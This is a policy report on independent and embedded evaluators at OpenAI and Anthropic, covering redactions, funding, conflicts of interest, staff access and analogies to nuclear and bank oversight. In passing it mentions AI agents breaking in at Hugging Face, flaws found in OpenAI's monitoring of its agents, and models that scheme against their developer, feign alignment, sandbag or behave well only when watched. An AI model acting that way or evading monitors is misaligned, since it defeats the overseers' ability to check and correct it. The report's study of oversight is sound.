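Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved, an unreleased prototype. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers. The investigators could read what the model had done, but couldn't rerun it under different conditions to find out what had triggered its behavior. They also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free API credits for this work.

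OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

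OpenAI published its own account on the same day, at 37 pages compared with 91 for the outside investigation (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the company's inquiry into why its safeguards failed, and says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI and advisers it engaged for an explanation of why the safeguards failed.

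### Testing the monitors

Two other researchers, one sent by METR and one by Redwood, were at OpenAI during the same weeks to test the system that monitors its agents for misbehavior. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

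The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. Their findings describe the system as of July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the pilot ended. There was good reason to keep most of the report private, because a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past it. Stopping the evaluators from disclosing redactions on their own is harder to justify. Wijk and colleagues, who worked at the same company that summer, could at least tell readers whether the redactions mattered. METR and Redwood expect more openness about redactions in future evaluations.

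In a similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR reported in March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring and security. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version (METR, 2026). METR did publish its view that the vulnerabilities it found did not severely undermine the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This is more useful to outsiders than knowing only that METR found problems, because it connects the test to a claim Anthropic had made publicly.

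### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. In the announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares them to examiners stationed inside banks. Anthropic's employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

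The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the networks). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about architecture details leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

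Both the architecture and the customer data could matter to a safety judgment. For example, evaluators rely heavily on what models write in their reasoning, and that evidence would be weaker if a new architecture let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Without customer data, METR will have trouble judging how often people misuse Claude.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. If METR objects, readers will at least know that something is missing and that a qualified person who saw it thought it should be public.

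CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR had published its own proposals the day before. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get the employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture,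 and has held early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic lists four conditions for anyone who evaluates frontier models. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, such as when a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. They need financial and operational independence from the developer, and enough access to learn how it trained its models and how its safeguards work. They also need the freedom to publish without prior restrictions, which SecureBio does not have.

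Anthropic has good reason to keep dangerous biological details out of SecureBio's reports, but it could do that by redacting them. The power to approve reports would also let it block a statement that its safeguards are inadequate, even one that contains no dangerous details. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

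On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their announcements at length on his blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can reach | Size or length |
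|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models; training data; test results; monitoring systems; some researchers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run in the first phase |
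| Transluce, a research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models; the tests and their results; safety documents; some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals | Researchers placed at OpenAI |

The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

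ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI and asked to analyze internal incidents, such as the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed assessment is narrower. METR can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR also plan a broader test of the company's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

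Apollo's task is the most clearly stated. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Readers can compare Apollo's findings with these claims because it named them in advance. Apollo plans two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

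OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI approves which employees assessors may contact. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

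Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system stopped recording for a week. Apollo could check the logs and publish any gap it found. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said. The rule has a sensible purpose, because the engineer might be mistaken and an attestation makes the company responsible for the statement. But an employee who isn't on the approved list can't raise a problem with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI knowing, so people with bad news about the company may keep quiet.

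Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for the same story that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions are consistent with this, since only the ones for Apollo and Transluce list researchers who can provide context. Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read the staff's Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

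OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally.

This is a fair defense of starting with small pilots, but it doesn't make the access like an employee's, because employees can ordinarily talk to a colleague without asking the company first. Mowshowitz raises what may be a more serious problem, that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The break-in investigation also left out the company's conduct. So far, outsiders have learned much more about the behavior of OpenAI's models than about the conduct of the company itself.

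### What the unpublished evidence changed

The embedded programs are too new to judge by their results. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of what access adds, because METR could compare a public argument with material the public never saw.

METR's review of the February report influenced the report itself. METR (2026) then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

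METR published two reviews of the August report. The second, from November 5, covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR released it alongside the results of its 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's internal data. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. The estimate is rough, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

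METR read both the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which a reader could not have established from the public version alone.

Readers can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR's text, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

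METR's earlier review, published on October 20, concerned misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

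Anthropic showed METR some examples that it had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Both reviews of the August report found that the public version gave too favorable a picture, one about the pace of research and the other about monitoring. Two reviews of one company's report are a small sample, and Anthropic deserves some credit for sharing material that weakened its own case. But the reviews are a reason to be cautious about risk reports that no outsider has compared with the private evidence.

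Even with this access, METR could not establish that Anthropic's models were free of misalignment. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A rating of "low" is weak evidence if the method would probably produce it whether or not the risk was low. More documents might not solve this problem, because it lies partly in the tests. The experiments on sandbagging and test recognition suggest that researchers can't yet reliably tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when there are signs that someone is watching.

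METR's main reason for accepting the "low" rating may not last either. If the risk was low in July because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection shrinks as they improve, and two weeks later METR estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as before.

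## Independence, confidentiality and the publication of findings

Anyone who accepts METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving has to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Whenever an evaluator sees more than it may publish, the public has to rely on the evaluator's word, even though the evaluator no longer relies on the developer's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish their conclusions.

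An evaluation benefits the public only if the evaluator would publish unfavourable findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to continue the work over time. In the 12 African evaluation projects the paper covers, teams that designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. METR is in a similar position at Anthropic, because it can design any test it likes but can't run one on an unreleased model if Anthropic closes its account.

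### Who selects, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI. A developer rarely needs to dismiss a critical evaluator, since it can let the contract end and hire another. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

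An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on their goodwill. METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their executives, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it gets free use of the companies' products and works with their unreleased models. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial", NPR reports. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, also point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

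Personal ties are harder to manage than financial ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, cites research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier developers. The two groups often know the same people and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. An evaluator who shares a developer's worries about misalignment may investigate it more thoroughly than an outsider would and neglect risks that interest neither of them.

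Equity is easier to deal with, because an evaluator who owns shares in a developer, or whose close relatives do, can stay out of evaluations of that developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many qualified people once worked for AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. Others may hope for a job at a company they are evaluating. Banning everyone with friends in the industry would exclude most people who can do the work, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest including people from other fields and keeping a record that connects each finding to its evidence. Others could then challenge a biased conclusion without having to prove the bias.

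### Accenture and the open letter

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt its Claude models, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the reputation of the models that Faculty examines.

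On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on embedded evaluators. The number of signatories later passed 200. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

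Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggests this. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention it. Anthropic did not reply. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

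The conflict makes favorable findings from Faculty less persuasive. It doesn't show that Faculty's work will be poor, and Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI could help Faculty notice problems that a research group would miss. Readers would have good reason to believe a report that Claude's safeguards were weak, because it would hurt Accenture's own sales, but if Faculty reported that they were strong, readers would want to know what separates its evaluators from the people who sell Claude projects.

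Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but the letter's conditions would not have required Goodfire to disclose that OpenAI had approached it.

### Payment by the developer, a pooled fund or public assignment

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the "importance and urgency of this work", but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". The table compares these options with METR's current position.

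| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | What could still influence the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer, as with Faculty | The developer | The developer | The evaluator's hope of more work |
| Payment by donors, as with METR | The developer decides whom to admit | Donors | The need for continued access and free computing |
| Voluntary pooled fund, proposed by Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Developers, through contributions | The threat that a large contributor will leave |
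| Public assignment, proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | A fund administrator created by law | Developers, through compulsory fees | Weak expertise or political pressure in the body that assigns the work |

When a developer selects and pays its own evaluators, they compete to please it, as also happens in credit ratings and financial audits. A nonprofit funded by donors does not depend on the developer for money, but the developer still controls access and can withdraw it if the nonprofit embarrasses it.

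Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, a fund run by an independent nonprofit would select and pay the evaluators. Developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. By Brundage and colleagues' loose estimates, even $10 million would cover a year of auditing at their second-highest level of assurance. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. A developer that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing or refuse to let the evaluators in.

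Meta voluntarily set up the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. It funded the board by initially putting $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before a contract ends early, which protects individual members well. But the money runs out, and Meta decides whether to add more, so the board as a whole still depends on the company it reviews.

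Compulsory fees would remove that dependence. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for each assignment. The fund administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids, and could rotate the work among qualified bidders. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Britain's financial regulator already has a milder power. It can order a review of a firm by an outside expert and appoint the expert itself, at the firm's expense.

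Public assignment is the best of these options for keeping developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but it needs a law and an agency that can tell good evaluators from bad ones. Until both exist, donors are probably the source of money least likely to compromise evaluators' independence, though METR's $71 million is unusual and smaller groups may not be able to raise as much.

### What confidentiality measures cost

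Developers who give evaluators access have reason to worry that secrets could reach a rival, the main fear in the talks that Reuters describes. They also have reason to worry about theft of a model's weights, since training a leading commercial model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Developers also hold customers' conversations, and a leak would harm people who never agreed to take part in an evaluation.

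Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit that works with several frontier developers is an obvious target for theft.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends that evaluators show they can protect secrets before they receive any, and that they receive "only the minimum information necessary". The second recommendation is sensible for a narrow test, such as repeating a published result. It works badly for an investigation, because nobody knows at the start which information will be necessary. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, needed a third visit to understand who had organized much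 of the agents' work.

Each precaution also makes the examination harder in some way. For the test of its monitoring, OpenAI required the use of company devices that never left the premises. Such devices make copying difficult, but evaluators can use only the software the company allows, and the company may be able to see which files they open and guess what they suspect. After evaluators leave, they can't recheck the data if someone questions a figure in their report.

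One measure under discussion in October was to have developers' employees observe embedded evaluators at work. An observer might stop someone from copying a file, but might also discourage an engineer from admitting that her team skipped a test.

Another proposal would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but there are few qualified evaluators, and those who saw only one company would find it hard to judge whether its practices were unusually weak. A long exclusive engagement can also make an evaluator dependent on one company. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate evaluators after a set period to avoid this, but rotation may send people who know one developer's secrets to its rival. A waiting period between engagements would help, provided that someone paid the evaluators during it.

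Separating METR's embedded team at Anthropic from the rest of METR prevents its other researchers from catching mistakes in the team's work, because they can't see it.

Kalkar and colleagues would rely more on penalties for leaking. Evaluators would sign enforceable confidentiality agreements and pass security checks, then work in controlled environments that restrict copying. Those who mishandled secrets could lose their official status and face legal action. This would let evaluators see more of the evidence, but a penalty can't make a leaked training method secret again, so developers will probably continue to withhold some things altogether.

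### Who controls the report

METR did its early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and says that nobody should regard the work as an audit.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the private talks to Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

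Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. One of the contracts already in use, which Reuters saw, can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

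A developer whose approval is required can stop a report's publication by doing nothing, whereas one that can only redact has to identify each passage it wants removed, and the rest is published. Redaction can still hide a lot when a contract defines "confidential" broadly. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Narrow categories of redactable material agreed in advance, like those in METR's current arrangement with Anthropic, are therefore safer than a general right to remove confidential material.

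A developer can also influence a report through comments. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary of METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. It would be foolish to stop company staff from commenting, because they can correct factual mistakes that an outsider would easily make. But many people will read only the summary, and its emphasis may affect them more than any single fact. Evaluators could publish the company's comments beside the report so that readers can judge which changes were corrections.

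Readers also need to know what the evaluator saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public material behind its conclusions, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where this material affected its conclusions, so readers can tell roughly which conclusions require trusting METR.

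Kalkar and colleagues want each report to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess. A finding of "insufficient evidence" discourages developers from withholding evidence only if someone acts on it. A regulator that treated this finding as a pass would reward the developer for withholding. A customer could increase the pressure to cooperate by refusing to buy the product until the developer supplied the evidence.

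### Staff as a source, and the OpenAI dismissals

Documents and logs leave out much of what an evaluator needs to know. A log may record that a safety test ended early but not that a manager stopped it to meet a deadline. Staff also know which records exist, and an evaluator can't request a file she has never heard of. Staff are more likely to volunteer this information in private, so METR asked for private interviews in its October proposals.

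That month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says they violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni and Korbak believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to Korbak, the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. According to Mowshowitz, all three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

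The two accounts may partly agree. Sending information to METR through an unapproved channel could both break a data policy and be a reasonable attempt to help an investigation. Without the messages and the rules that applied to them, an outsider can't tell whether dismissal was justified.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on the answer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni is a party to the dispute, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. Still, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with an evaluator has a reason to say less to the next evaluator.

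California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, but it does little for an engineer who only wants to tell an evaluator that a chart is misleading. The open letter's signatories call for protection from retaliation. Koivula and Tlaie propose penalties for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for evaluators to report interference. Staff would also need a written rule on what they may share. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risk comes close to such a rule. OpenAI's approved list is also clear, but it mostly covers whom an evaluator may talk to.

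### A design that separates the powers

Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) propose dividing these powers among several bodies, so that no organization both makes the rules and checks its own compliance. Their example is a tutoring program for schools, built on a frontier model.

Legislators would first decide which uses need an independent evaluation. A supervising body would then decide which evaluators qualified for which kinds of work, but would not run evaluations itself. The fund administrator would assign a qualified evaluator with experience in both education and AI. The evaluator would have to document and justify any departure from the plan it wrote before testing. Its report would separate the results of planned tests from exploratory findings, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as the answer to the original question.

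An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access to evidence. After receiving the findings, the company could dispute them or fix the problems. The evaluator would test the fixes, and a panel of other evaluators could review a disputed finding. The fund would pay for that panel from a reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Evaluators would earn the same whether or not they found failures.

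Different readers would receive different reports.

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The evaluated company and the supervising body; a regulator or court where action is needed | The full report and record, including confidential material |
| The arbitration authority or review panel | The parts relevant to the dispute |
| A business that uses another company's model | Findings about its own use, without the developer's secrets |
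| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns across many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits |

This is better than giving everyone the same redacted report, because a regulator could act on evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, but the supervising body would hold the full record and could check the work. It would re-examine a mix of randomly chosen cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints, and could suspend or remove a careless evaluator.

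Most of the design is untested for AI. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies, including the supervising body and the fund administrator, do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work. Nobody has settled how to certify an AI evaluator, or how to protect trade secrets during an evaluation enough that companies cooperate without letting them hide evidence. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they work in the field that the compulsory fees would support.

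Speed may be the hardest problem. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, and want each finding to apply only to the version the evaluator tested. Bidding, approval of the plan, arbitration and retesting could easily take longer, so the final report might describe a model that customers no longer use. The design suits a school's tutoring program, which can stay on one version during the evaluation. It is less suited to a frontier developer's internal models, because they keep changing and the danger may lie in how the whole company uses them. For those, METR's regular assessments of a company seem more promising, if a law let someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

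## Nuclear inspection, bank supervision and financial audit

For decades, governments have run arrangements in other fields that resemble the one Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI. Nuclear inspectors check what states declare, examiners work inside large banks, and accountants audit companies' books. AI proposals borrow from all three. Brundage and colleagues take ideas from arms control and financial audit, and Anthropic compares METR's embedded team to bank examiners. The three older systems have each failed badly at least once, for different reasons.

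### Iraq's undeclared uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kerr and Nikitin (2017) explain in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that each state gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and facilities, which inspectors then verify. Much of this work is bookkeeping with physical checks. If 100 kilograms of uranium enter a plant and 90 leave it, the operator has to account for the other 10.

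The agreements cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. Until 1991, though, inspectors in practice went to declared facilities and judged each one separately.

In Iraq, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the Tuwaitha research center twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that the declared facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Journalists had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information about it.

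After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to inspect. Iraq first denied having any weapons-usable material. In May 1991, inspectors found that the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha had been emptied and rubble scattered to hide what they had contained. The site at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, had a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Veterans of the American wartime bomb program studied photographs of the buildings, and new intelligence pointed to uranium enrichment using giant magnets.

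The next team went to a military camp where the magnets were supposed to be. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team later arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium and to holding nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

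The inspectors had little trouble finding most of the material that Iraq had declared before the war. The declaration was largely correct but very incomplete, and two visits a year to the declared buildings could not have revealed what Iraq had left out. Discovering the omissions required Iraq's defeat in the war, aerial photographs and unusually strong legal powers. In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, one participant calls these "dream conditions for verification".

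Evaluators of AI companies often work under conditions closer to what inspectors faced at Tuwaitha before the war. METR's current agreement with OpenAI, for example, covers a single training run. Even if METR finds nothing wrong with that run, it will have learned little about the others.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997, IAEA member states adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its basic agreement. Kerr and Nikitin list what a signatory must declare, including uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialized equipment. The state must also describe the use and contents of every building near a declared facility. This requirement would have covered the buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors never entered.

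The protocol also lets inspectors request access to any location with at least 24 hours' notice. For some inspections at declared facilities, two hours' notice is enough. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory to be tested for traces of undeclared material. This makes hiding a program harder, because cleaning every trace of uranium from a building is much more difficult than trucking away magnets in an afternoon.

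Even with this access, the IAEA is slow to conclude that nothing is missing. In June 2026 the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said that the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. For those 63, the agency vouches only for the material the state has declared. AI auditors could likewise state whether they are vouching for the whole company or only for what it showed them.

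Inspectors can have a binding right of access and still be kept out, as has happened in Iran. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. After Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites that month, Iran suspended cooperation. It argues that normal inspections are legally untenable while the threat of attack continues. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that nothing allows Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. It also reports that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

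Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, not far below the level needed for a bomb. The agency no longer knows where that uranium is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Its board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September. A finding of "insufficient evidence" ought to work this way. The state that withholds evidence isn't excused, and the matter goes to a body with more power, though that body may still fail to agree on what to do.

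Governments can probably compel AI companies more easily than they can compel states, because a company has offices and bank accounts within reach of a court. A treaty on AI between rival governments would bring back the difficulty of compelling a state, as with Iran.

A bigger weakness of the nuclear analogy is that AI has nothing like uranium to count. Stealing a kilogram of uranium leaves the stock a kilogram short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact. Computing power is the nearest substitute, and a large training run needs a lot of electricity, as Tarmiya did. But electricity use doesn't show what a model learned to do, and a model can cause serious harm long after training ends. AI evaluators may also disagree about what to measure, whereas two laboratories measuring the enrichment of the same uranium sample can expect to agree on the result.

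### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Federal Reserve examiners work permanently at the largest US banks, where they read internal reports and question staff. The bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes what they find. Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* describes two kinds of confidential warning that examiners use to tell a bank to fix a deficiency, "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention".

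The public rarely sees these warnings. Federal regulations in the eCFR classify examination reports and anything derived from them as confidential supervisory information. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that regulators treat the reports as their own property and that disclosing them without permission carries severe penalties. A bank therefore can't publish even a favorable report. Regulators keep the reports secret partly because news of a weakness could lead depositors to rush to withdraw their money.

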